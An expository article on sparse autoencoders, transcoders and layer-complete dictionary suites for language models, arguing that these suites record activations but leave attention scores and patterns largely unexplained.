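# What Layer-Complete Sparse Dictionary Suites Leave Out of a Language Model's Computation

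## Transformers, sparse autoencoders and the sites the suites cover

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes at each token how probable every possible next token is. Nearly all current models do this with a transformer, a neural network made of many layers of the same design. The network's intermediate results, called activations, are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. One of its main tools is the sparse dictionary, a separate, much shallower network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as the presence of an idiom.

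Most early dictionaries covered a very small model or a single layer of a larger one. From 2024 on, research groups released layer-complete suites, which have at least one dictionary for every layer of a model at each chosen site. A site is a place inside a layer, such as the output of one of its two blocks, where activations are collected to train a dictionary. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 are such suites, and all three cover the residual stream, the attention block and the MLP. A layer also does a good deal of computation between those sites.

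### One token through one layer

If a text contains "blackboard" and "black" appears again a little later, "board" is a good guess for the next token. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* to show what an attention block contributes.

At every token position, the model keeps a vector of $d$ numbers called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, $d$ is 4,096. The stream starts as the embedding, a learned vector that depends only on the token. Each layer then adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Later layers can access what earlier layers computed only through the residual stream, which is why *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls it a bottleneck.

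A normalisation step rescales the stream before it enters a block. The Gemma 2 models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. They apply it at the start and end of each block.

The attention block is the part of the layer that moves information from one position to another. It contains $H$ heads, which work in parallel. Let $X$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the normalised vectors at the $n$ token positions. In the notation of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, head $i$ first computes

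$$Q_i = XW_i^Q, \qquad K_i = XW_i^K, \qquad V_i = XW_i^V .$$

Here $W_i^Q$, $W_i^K$ and $W_i^V$ are learned matrices with $d$ rows and $d_h$ columns, and $d_h$, the size of a head, equals $d/H$ in the standard design. Each position thereby gets a query (its row of $Q_i$), a key (its row of $K_i$) and a value (its row of $V_i$). The head then takes the dot product of every query with every key. Writing $S_i$ for the scaled result,

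$$S_i = \frac{Q_iK_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad A_i = \mathrm{softmax}(S_i), \qquad Z_i = A_iV_i .$$

The entry of $S_i$ in row $t$ and column $s$ is the attention score for positions $t$ and $s$. Gemma and Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before taking the dot product, a step these equations omit. A mask excludes every position after $t$ because the model must not use later tokens. The softmax exponentiates the remaining scores in each row and divides them by their sum, giving positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 6, 2 and 1 become weights of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. These weights form the matrix $A_i$, called the attention pattern. Row $t$ of $Z_i$ is an average of the value vectors at positions up to $t$, weighted by row $t$ of $A_i$.

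In the blackboard text, let $t$ be the second "black" and $s$ the token "board". Many models contain induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. In such a head, the query at $t$ encodes that the current token is "black", and the key at $s$ encodes that the token before it was "black". The query and key match, so the attention score is high and $Z_i$ at position $t$ is close to the value vector of "board".

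A last matrix returns the heads' results to the residual stream. With $Z = [Z_1, \dots, Z_H]$ for the head outputs laid side by side, the block's output is

$$O = ZW^O = \sum_{i=1}^{H} Z_iW_i^O ,$$

where $W^O$ is a learned $d \times d$ matrix and $W_i^O$ is the part of it that multiplies head $i$. The model adds $O$ to the stream.

The MLP comes next and treats each position separately. It multiplies the normalised stream by a learned matrix to get a longer vector, applies a non-linear function to the entries, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers. Gemma 2 uses a variant with an additional gate. The model also adds the MLP's output to the stream, and the next layer begins.

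### Sparse autoencoders

In practice, a single neuron, meaning one entry of such a vector, is active for many unrelated concepts, although researchers once hoped that each would stand for just one. The announcement of the first suite, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the example of a model that uses the concept of relativity when answering a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs when writing about omelettes, but seldom uses both at once. If any one activation mixes only a few concepts out of a very large number, a method that looks for sparse mixtures may be able to separate them.

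A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is such a method. Given an activation vector $x$ of length $d$, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

In the first equation, the encoder, the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and the bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ turn $x$ into $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $d$, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each nonzero number by its own column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, then adds the results and a bias $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The difference, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error.

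There are several choices for $\sigma$. TopK, which Llama Scope builds on, keeps the $K$ largest numbers. JumpReLU, the choice in both Gemma suites, gives each of the $M$ numbers a learned threshold and zeroes whatever falls below it, so that the count of survivors can differ from token to token. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 ,$$

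the squared error plus a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, on the number of non-zero entries in $f(x)$. Nobody supplies labels. People read meanings into the learned directions afterwards, usually by looking at the passages of text on which each one is most active.

Researchers used to call these learned units "features", which blurs the distinction between the units and what the model represents. Lieberum and colleagues call a unit of the dictionary, with its direction and activation, a latent, and keep "feature" for a property that the model is supposed to represent. One can then test whether a given latent matches a feature. Kissane and colleagues did so for a "board" latent in a two-layer model by comparing its activity with a simple check for texts of the blackboard type. The two agreed closely at high activation levels, but at low levels the latent was also active on some texts that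 did not fit. In a million tokens they found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the latent was inactive. They read all 68 and judged that "board" was not the right prediction in any of them, often because the text repeated some other phrase more strongly. Few latents are examined this closely. For GPT-2 Small, an older model with 12 layers, the same researchers looked at 30 random latents per layer and rated about 80 percent interpretable on average, but warned that the samples were small and human judgement fallible.

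### Measuring a dictionary

The width of a dictionary, $M$, is its number of latents. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A dictionary with a low L0 is easier to interpret but usually less accurate, so makers of suites usually release several versions of each dictionary with different L0s.

Two measures of exactness recur. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with that of a trivial guess, the average activation $\bar{x}$ over the dataset:

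$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2} .$$

An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of one means that the SAE does no better than the average activation. The FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they affect the model's predictions. The second measure, added language-model loss (or delta loss), is the rise in the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) when researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at the dictionary's site and run the remaining layers from there. Kissane and colleagues express this as a percentage called loss recovered, on which a perfect reconstruction gets 100 and replacing the activation with zeros gets 0. Their attention dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small recovered 76 percent with 20 latents active on average, and the one for layer 2 recovered 90 percent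 with 16.

Added loss is hard to compare across sites. Lieberum and colleagues found that it was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for those on attention or MLP outputs, although FVU was roughly the same at all three. They suggest that each block's output is a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in that output has little effect downstream, whereas an error in the stream itself reaches every later layer. A low added loss for an attention SAE is therefore weak evidence that it has captured most of what the block does, because the score partly reflects how little the model depends on any one block.

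### Transcoders

An SAE describes a vector. It gives no account of how the model arrived at that vector from the one before. For the MLP, researchers have a variant that does, the transcoder. It has the same encoder and decoder, but it takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output $y_{\mathrm{MLP}}(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TC}} = \lVert y_{\mathrm{MLP}}(x) - \hat{y}(f(x)) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

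with a sparsity penalty as before. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the whole MLP. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, point to the benefit: if one holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between a latent in one transcoder and a latent in a later one becomes linear, and an analyst can work out how much the first contributed to the second. The condition takes the attention patterns as given and leaves their origin aside.

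Evidence on how transcoders compare with SAEs is mixed. In earlier work on GPT-2 Small, transcoders performed at least as well as SAEs trained on MLP outputs. On Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders added more loss than SAEs at equal L0, but could not tell whether the cause was the newer model's design, the training method or a coding error. The skip transcoder, a later refinement, adds a term $W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$ to the prediction, so that a linear map can handle the linear part of the MLP's behaviour and the latents can handle the rest. McDougall and colleagues report that this lowered the FVU at a given L0.

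### The three suites

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 and published the paper in August. The suite covers every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of the 27B model. Its three sites per layer are the attention heads' outputs, the MLP's output after the normalisation that follows it, and the residual stream after the MLP. The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42, so with two dictionary widths at every site, the core of the suite has 408 dictionaries. The full release has more than 30 million latents, many of them probably overlapping, and more than 2,000 sets of weights, counting each sparsity level separately. Lieberum and colleagues trained the dictionaries on activations from ordinary text, excluding special tokens such as the beginning-of-sequence token. They also trained one set of transcoders, for the 2B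 model. The project used more than a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3 and filled about 20 pebibytes of disk.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai released Llama Scope in October 2024. It consists of 256 dictionaries for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and covers every layer at widths of about 32,000 and 128,000. Its sites include the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the team's newer release, for Qwen3-1.7B, which combines MLP transcoders with sparse units for attention.

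Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, extends the approach to the Gemma 3 family, which has five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. McDougall and colleagues kept the three sites of the first suite and added transcoders, with and without the skip term, for every layer of every model. For the instruction-tuned versions, they trained the finished dictionaries further on the models' own replies to users. The release also includes some dictionaries that span several layers.

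A suite can cover every layer of a model without covering every site within each layer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven Qwen models, but its SAEs are only for the residual stream.

The Gemma and Llama suites also differ in what they mean by an attention site. Both Gemma suites train on $Z$, the concatenated head outputs before the output matrix. Llama Scope trains on $O$, the block's output after that matrix, a difference that Wang and colleagues, who come from the OpenMOSS team, point out themselves. The case for $Z$ comes from Kissane and colleagues. Since $Z$ keeps the heads side by side, each latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ divides into one slice $\mathbf{d}_{j,k}$ per head $k$, and the relative length of a slice,

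$$h_{j,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{j,k}\rVert_2}{\sum_{l=1}^{H} \lVert \mathbf{d}_{j,l}\rVert_2} ,$$

indicates how much of the latent comes from that head. They used this score to go through all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90 percent of them have several unrelated roles. In $O$ the heads' contributions are already summed, and this bookkeeping is no longer possible.

Kissane and colleagues expected the two sites to yield the same features, because $O$ is a linear function of $Z$. Wang and colleagues later found that attention outputs in several model families spread over only about 60 percent of the available dimensions, against about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and they traced much of the narrowing to $W^O$. A direction that $W^O$ nearly cancels can still take up latents in a dictionary for $Z$, though it hardly reaches the rest of the model,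 so the features at the two sites may differ somewhat. The narrow spread may also be a problem for dictionaries trained on $O$. In Llama Scope's own dictionaries, the sites whose activations spread over fewer dimensions had more dead latents, meaning latents that never became active in ten million tokens. When Wang and colleagues trained a new attention dictionary with a million latents, 87 percent were dead under the usual method. Initialising the latents within the subspace that the activations mainly occupy, together with changing the optimiser, brought the share below 1 percent. Wang and colleagues call the narrow activations a primary driver of dead latents in their introduction, but they concede in their discussion that the evidence is a strong correlation and the causal mechanism is unresolved.

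For the question of what the suites omit, $Z$ and $O$ are more alike than different, since both come after the softmax. None of the three suites trains a dictionary on the queries, the keys, the scores $S_i$ or the pattern $A_i$. In the blackboard text, a latent at either site can represent that "board" is due next, but the query-key match that caused this happened earlier in the block.

### Why every layer, and what a complete list would offer

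The makers covered all layers in order to study circuits, which are sets of components, usually in different layers, that together produce some behaviour. A much-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It depends on heads in early, middle and late layers, some of which detect the repeated name while others copy the remaining one to the output. A dictionary for one layer shows only one stage of this process. Lieberum and colleagues considered a comprehensive suite essential for circuit analysis in larger models, and thought it might be needed to answer questions such as what happens when a model reasons step by step. McDougall and colleagues gave the same reason for the second suite, and added the multi-layer dictionaries because some features seem to be spread over several layers.

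Full coverage also suggests a more ambitious use, a feature inventory, which is a list presented as containing every feature a model uses. An auditor could search such a list for features connected with, say, deceiving the user, and finding none would be good evidence that the model has none. This inference fails if the suite leaves features out, because a deception feature could be among them. Google DeepMind came close to the idea of an inventory in its announcement, where it hoped that SAEs would find the features the model really uses and thought these might number "millions or even billions". Lieberum and colleagues did not present Gemma Scope as an inventory. They wrote that SAEs entirely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and they listed measuring how much is missing as an open problem.

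## Recording activations and explaining computation

A claim that a suite captures some quantity inside a model can mean that the quantity is recorded, reconstructed or explained. It is recorded if an analyst who has the model's weights can read it at a trained site or compute it from the activations there. It is reconstructed if the dictionary's latents rebuild it accurately, and explained if the latents and weights show how the model produced it. Recording requires only access to the right activations, not a dictionary. An SAE with very low error on the MLP output reconstructs that output but doesn't show how the model produced it.

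### The argument that nothing is missing

Suppose that a suite's residual-stream dictionaries were perfect, so that their latents rebuilt the stream exactly at every position and layer. There is a strong argument that the suite would then miss nothing. Let $h_p^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream at position $p$ as it enters layer $\ell$. To process a text up to position $t$, the layer uses only the vectors $h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}$, their order and its own fixed weights. The next layer does the same with the result, and so on to the end, so that

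$$P(\text{next token}) = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for all the layers from $\ell$ onwards. How the model arrived at these vectors makes no further difference.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, call this the residual Markov property. Models normally store the keys and values of all past tokens, which takes a lot of memory, and the researchers wanted to recompute them instead. In six models with up to 4 billion parameters, the recomputed keys and values exactly matched the stored ones in every layer with ordinary attention. They also gave a small model the questions "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?", and replaced the residual stream in the second run with the one from the first. Whichever of the 30 layers they did this at, the model answered "Canberra", with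 the same probabilities as in the first run. This result was almost certain in advance, because the same weights were applied to the same vectors.

Gemma 3, the family that Gemma Scope 2 covers, complicates this argument. In the 4B model, 29 of the 34 layers use sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. In those layers the recomputed values still matched, but the keys did not, because their rotation depended on the token's place in the window. When Qasim and colleagues ran the model on recomputed keys, its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2 percent to 25.0 percent, close to guessing. The full state therefore includes each token's position and the range of tokens that each layer can attend to. Both are easy to record, so the argument needs only a small amendment.

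Recording a model's computation is easy, because the input text and the weights already determine everything the model does. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) show that the activations also determine the text. They prove that, for a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights, two different texts have zero probability of producing the same final vector at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this property. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two texts that produced the same vector. Their algorithm recovers a text from the residual stream at one layer by taking each position in order and trying tokens until one yields the observed vector.

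One layer's residual stream therefore carries the same information as the input text. If recording activations were enough to explain computation, the text would already be a complete description of what the model does with it, and dictionaries would be unnecessary. Information can also be present but hard to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same inversion problem, in which a single correct answer certainly exists, and identifies the difficulty as computing that answer efficiently.

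### The rule that turns one state into the next

Perfect residual-stream dictionaries would list the active latents before and after a layer. They would not show which earlier latents caused which later ones, or what the layer would have done if different latents had been active before it. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues consider SAEs a poor fit for circuit analysis because SAEs "decompose representations rather than computations".

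*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose a latent for Polish surnames is active before an MLP, and an experiment shows that on some text it is an important cause of a particular latent after the MLP. Even knowing the exact states on that text would not tell us whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether there are texts on which the Polish-surname latent is active and the later one is not. Averaging over many texts gives a general tendency but loses the information about what mattered on any one of them.

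The model's public weights specify the rule, but in terms of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Dictionaries were supposed to solve this problem. An explanation would have to express the rule in terms of latents, in a way that also holds on other texts.

The table goes through one layer in order. Its third column assumes exact access to the trained sites, the token positions and the weights. For Llama Scope, the table follows He, Shu and colleagues (2024), who trained three kinds of SAE and a transcoder at every layer.

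| Quantity | Dictionary in the three suites | How to compute it from trained sites | Explained by latents and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | None | From the incoming residual stream and the position | Partly: a sum over incoming latents if normalisation is held fixed |
| Keys | None | From the incoming residual stream and the position | Partly, as for queries |
| Values | None | From the incoming residual stream | Partly, as for queries |
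| Attention scores | None | From queries and keys | No |
| Attention pattern | None | From the scores, by the softmax | No |
| Head outputs | Both Gemma suites; Llama Scope covers only their combined output | From the pattern and values, or directly in the Gemma suites | Only if one takes the pattern as given |
| Mid-layer residual stream | None | Outgoing residual stream minus MLP output | Only if one takes the pattern as given |
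| Normalisation scale | None | Root mean square of the vector that the model normalises | No |
| MLP neurons | None | From the mid-layer residual stream | No |
| MLP output | All three | Directly | Approximately, where there is a transcoder |

Every row has an entry in the third column, which is again the argument for completeness. The last column has far fewer entries. For the attention scores, an analyst would have to work out how query-side latents combine with key-side latents, and the suites do not provide this.

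### Two patterns with the same output

Suppose that a head at position $t$ gives all its attention to two earlier tokens with value vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$. As in the general formula, its output is the average of the two, weighted by the pattern. If the value vectors happen to be equal, $v_1 = v_2 = v$, then

$$0.9\,v + 0.1\,v \;=\; v \;=\; 0.1\,v + 0.9\,v .$$

A dictionary trained on the output receives the same vector $v$ in both cases, so the same latents are active at the same strengths. Even a wider or more accurate dictionary could not distinguish the two patterns.

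This happens in the first layer of a Gemma or Llama model, where the residual stream is just the token's embedding, and the rotation that encodes position applies to queries and keys but not to values. If "board" occurs twice in a text, its two value vectors in that layer are identical. The keys differ by their rotation, so a head can still attend more to one copy than the other. A gap of about 2.2 between the two attention scores is enough to produce weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

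Two versions of the model could differ only in this head's query and key matrices, so that the head puts 0.9 of its attention on the nearer token in one version and on the farther token in the other. On the text with two copies of "board", both versions have the same residual stream entering the layer and the same head output at $t$. If the first "board" becomes "bird", the head returns $0.9\,v_{\text{board}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{bird}}$ in the nearer-token version and $0.1\,v_{\text{board}} + 0.9\,v_{\text{bird}}$ in the other. Someone who had only the latents from the original text, before and after the head, could not have predicted which of these the head would return.

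Different patterns can give the same output even when no two value vectors are equal. The pattern at position $t$ has $t$ entries, while the head's output has $d_h$ numbers. Once $t$ is larger than $d_h + 1$, some small change to the pattern always leaves the output the same while keeping the weights positive and their sum at one. Heads in Gemma 3 4B have a size of 256, so from position 258 onwards a head's output does not determine its pattern, even when every value vector is known.

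Given enough text, an analyst would notice that the two versions produce different statistics. But the output latents would show only that the heads retrieve different things. They would not show the reason, a preference for near or far tokens, because that preference is in the attention scores.

### Do transcoders explain the MLP half?

A defender of the suites can reply that this point concerns attention, and that the transcoders in Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 provide a rule for the MLP.

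The reply has a good deal in its favour. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of latent $i$ in one transcoder to latent $j$ in a later one, at the same position, is

$$z_i \,\big(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of the earlier latent, $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction and $\mathbf{e}_j$ the encoder direction of the later one. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product is a fixed property of the two dictionaries, so it can help answer general questions like the one about surnames. With SAEs, the corresponding factor is a derivative through the MLP and changes from text to text. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated from the weights alone how strongly each token in the vocabulary would feed it. The top of the list consisted of pieces of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski".

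A transcoder is still a different network from the MLP it imitates. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function and fail on unusual inputs. They tested cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In one test, they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with these transcoders, and the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the prompts. They had chosen prompts that the model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

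To study single prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model that matches the original exactly. They add an error term at every layer and position for whatever the transcoders missed, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their original values. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this match holds "only on the given input", since the error terms are specific to that input. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the latents explain the computation. A better guide is the replacement score, the share of the influence from input tokens to output that runs through latents and avoids the error terms. For one sample prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders but only 0.37 with per-layer ones, the kind the suites mainly offer. Large errors remain in newer work. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and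 colleagues, 2026), the best transcoder for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model left about 27 percent of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained.

Ameisen and colleagues also changed latents in the replacement model and made the corresponding changes in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The sizes of the effects also differed a lot, which they suspect is partly because the normalisation scales were fixed.

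The most direct comparison with the MLP itself is Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They searched 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to find "neuron features", which are latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In late layers, neuron features account for around half of all latent activations, although they are a small part of most dictionaries.

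They then compared Jacobians, the tables of how much each output number responds to a small change in each input number. For a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder suite on Gemma 3 4B, the agreement with the real MLP came mostly from neuron features. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, with no training, did as well as the full transcoder or better. Neuron features were also far more stable. At a width of 32,000, about 94 percent of them reappeared in a second training run, compared with about 9 percent of the other latents. The introduction's claim that only neuron features recur is slightly too strong, because at a width of a million about half of the recurring latents were of the other kind.

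The remaining latents can still be useful. Many of them pick out specific things that single neurons do not. For three quarters of the two-word phrases tested, the best latent was most active on the phrase itself, which was true of almost no neuron. Transcoders also had lower reconstruction errors than the reduced MLPs, but after a small trained correction, the reduced MLPs disturbed the model's predictions less. A transcoder latent may therefore represent something recognisable in the MLP's output without corresponding to a step in how the MLP computes it. For the MLP half, the claim to have explained the computation is fair for some latents, mostly in later layers, and unproven for many others.

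Even an exact copy of the MLP's rule would take as input the mid-layer residual stream, to which attention has already contributed. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first trace contributions in GPT-2 Small through transcoders and values, where everything is linear once the attention pattern is fixed. They then analyse the important attention scores separately. Ameisen and colleagues leave out that second step, so their graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model correctly continues with "DAG", their graph traces each of the three letters back to its word, but "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend.

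## Why an attention head attends where it does

In the blackboard text, an induction head at the second "black" attends to "board" because a query matches a key. The attention score depends on two residual-stream vectors, one at the query position and one at the key position, and all three suites have dictionaries that break those vectors into latents. An analyst can therefore make this kind of explanation precise by calculating how much each pair of latents adds to the score. Explaining the attention pattern is harder, because the softmax makes the weight on each key position depend on the scores at all the others.

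### Splitting a score into pairs of latents

Consider a single head, and let $x_t$ and $x_s$ be the residual-stream vectors at a destination position $t$ and a source position $s$, written as columns. If one leaves out normalisation and the rotation for position, the attention score is

$$S_{ts} = x_t^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s, \qquad \Omega = \frac{W^Q (W^K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

This expression is bilinear: with $x_s$ fixed it is linear in $x_t$, and the reverse. So if each vector is a sum, one can multiply the two sums out term by term. A residual-stream SAE supplies the sums:

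$$x_t = \sum_i z_{t,i}\,\mathbf{d}_i + b + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_s = \sum_j z_{s,j}\,\mathbf{d}_j + b + \varepsilon_s .$$

Here $z_{t,i}$ is the activation of latent $i$ at position $t$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction, $b$ is the decoder's bias and $\varepsilon_t$ is the reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

$$S_{ts} = \sum_{i,j} z_{t,i}\,z_{s,j}\,w_{ij} \;+\; \sum_j z_{s,j}\,b^{\top}\Omega\,\mathbf{d}_j \;+\; \sum_i z_{t,i}\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\Omega\,b \;+\; b^{\top}\Omega\,b \;+\; E_{ts}, \qquad w_{ij} = \mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\Omega\,\mathbf{d}_j ,$$

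where $E_{ts}$ collects every term with an error on at least one side. Each side contributes a latent, the bias or the error, so there are nine kinds of term.

| Query side | Latent at the source | Bias at the source | Error at the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | Query-key interaction | Same for every source | Unexplained |
| Bias | Standing preference for certain sources | Same for every source | Unexplained |
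| Error | Unexplained | Same for every source | Unexplained |

A query-key interaction is the contribution to the attention score from one latent at the destination and one at the source. Its weight $w_{ij}$ is fixed by the head and the dictionary, and only the two activations depend on the text. A term that pairs the query-side bias with a source latent raises or lowers the score in the same way whatever the current token is. The terms in the "bias at the source" column add the same amount to every score in the row, which doesn't change the softmax output because the common factor cancels when the softmax divides by the sum.

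Gemma and Llama models divide each vector by its root mean square before computing queries and keys. The decomposition stays exact on a given text if the analyst holds those scales at their observed values. But the scale differs from source to source, so the shared terms are only roughly equal. Rotary position encoding also makes each $w_{ij}$ depend on the distance between the two tokens.

Ge and colleagues did this kind of decomposition for GPT-2 Small in 2024. In the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", an induction head at the second "Web" attends to the first "M". The pairs that contributed most combined a latent for "Web" with a latent for tokens that follow "Web", much as in the blackboard story. They also found an early head that attended to square brackets regardless of the current token, mainly because a bias term in the head interacted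 with latents for brackets.

Their third case shows that latents can reveal two mechanisms where a description in terms of heads shows only one. In the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 Small finds the right name whichever of the two comes first, and it uses the same heads both times. When the text begins "When John and Mary", the last token attends to "Mary" through a latent for an entity that comes after "and". In the swapped version, its attention depends on a latent for the likely main topic of the text.

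### From scores to a pattern

Fully explaining one attention score does not explain the attention, as an invented example shows. Suppose two latents are active at the second "black", each with activation 2. Latent A stands for "the current token is 'black'" and latent B for "a noun is likely next". On the source side, latent C stands for "the previous token was 'black'" and latent D for "noun". The head's weights are $w_{AC} = 1$ and $w_{BD} = 2$, and the other two pairs have weight zero. There are three source positions.

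| Source | C | D | A with C | B with D | Score | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "board" | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.909 |
| "chalk" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.045 |
| "teacher" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.045 |

The noun pair adds 4 to the score of every source, so it doesn't explain why "board" gets more attention than the other two, even though it is the largest term in that word's score of 7. Without latent B in the query, the scores become 3, 0 and 0, and the attention weights don't change. Without latent A, all three scores are 4, and each source gets a third of the attention.

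If "chalk" is replaced with "bird", and "bird" follows another "black", C is active there too at 1.5. The scores are then 7, 7 and 4, and the weight on "board" drops from 0.909 to 0.488, even though the score for "board" and all of its terms stay the same.

The decomposition does explain comparisons. From the definition of the softmax,

$$\ln\frac{A_{ts}}{A_{ts'}} = S_{ts} - S_{ts'} ,$$

so one can subtract the scores of two sources term by term and see which pairs favour one over the other. For "board" against "chalk" the difference is 3, all of it from A with C. To explain the weight of 0.909 itself, one has to do this for every source that could have taken a substantial share.

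In this example, if a researcher removes latent D at "board" only, the scores become 3, 4 and 4, and the weight on "board" falls to 0.155. Suppressing a latent at one position can thus divert attention away from that position even when the latent is equally active at all the competing positions. Such a result shows that the position needed the latent to receive the most attention, but not that the latent distinguished it from the others.

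### How many pairs there are

In real dictionaries, far more than two latents are active at each position. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active latents per token in their replacement model. With 100 at the query position and 100 at the key position, one head's score for one pair of tokens has 10,000 query-key interactions. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of positions, so each head has about five billion interactions.

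One can also look for all the pairs of latents that could interact, whatever the text. A dictionary with 16,384 latents, a common width in Gemma Scope, gives $16{,}384^2$, or about 268 million, possible pairs per head. Gemma 2 9B has 16 heads in each of its 42 layers, so the model has about 180 billion. Most of these pairs will have nonzero weights even when the latents are unrelated. Each head projects all 16,384 latent directions into 256 dimensions, where they can't all be at right angles, so unrelated latents get small accidental weights.

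Some of this abundance comes from the choice of dictionary. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead split scores in GPT-2 Small along the singular vectors of $\Omega$, which are paired query and key directions that depend only on the head. A score then has at most 64 terms, the size of a head, and they typically needed 20 or fewer, often just two or three. Their rule for discarding noise drops the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, so only positive terms remain and the explanation omits anything that lowered the score. These directions also lack labels, whereas the suites' latents already have descriptions. Other researchers train dictionaries directly on queries and keys, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a way to find matching query and key features without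 a trained dictionary.

### Why circuit tracing froze the patterns

Ameisen and colleagues present each analysis as an attribution graph, a diagram of how active latents influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. They wanted the influences to be linear, so that the arrows into a latent would add up to its input. Attention stands in the way, because changing the residual stream at a source changes both the value there and the pattern. For a small change in the inputs, the change in a head's output at $t$ is

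$$\delta\Big(\sum_s A_{ts}\,v_s\Big) = \sum_s A_{ts}\,\delta v_s \;+\; \sum_s (\delta A_{ts})\,v_s .$$

Freezing the attention pattern means treating $A_{ts}$ as a constant and dropping the second sum. A latent then gets credit for information it contributed to the values, but not for drawing attention toward or away from a token. The question of why the head attends there can then wait. Ameisen and colleagues saw that they could return to it using pairs of latents, but put it off partly because of what they call a quadratic explosion in complexity.

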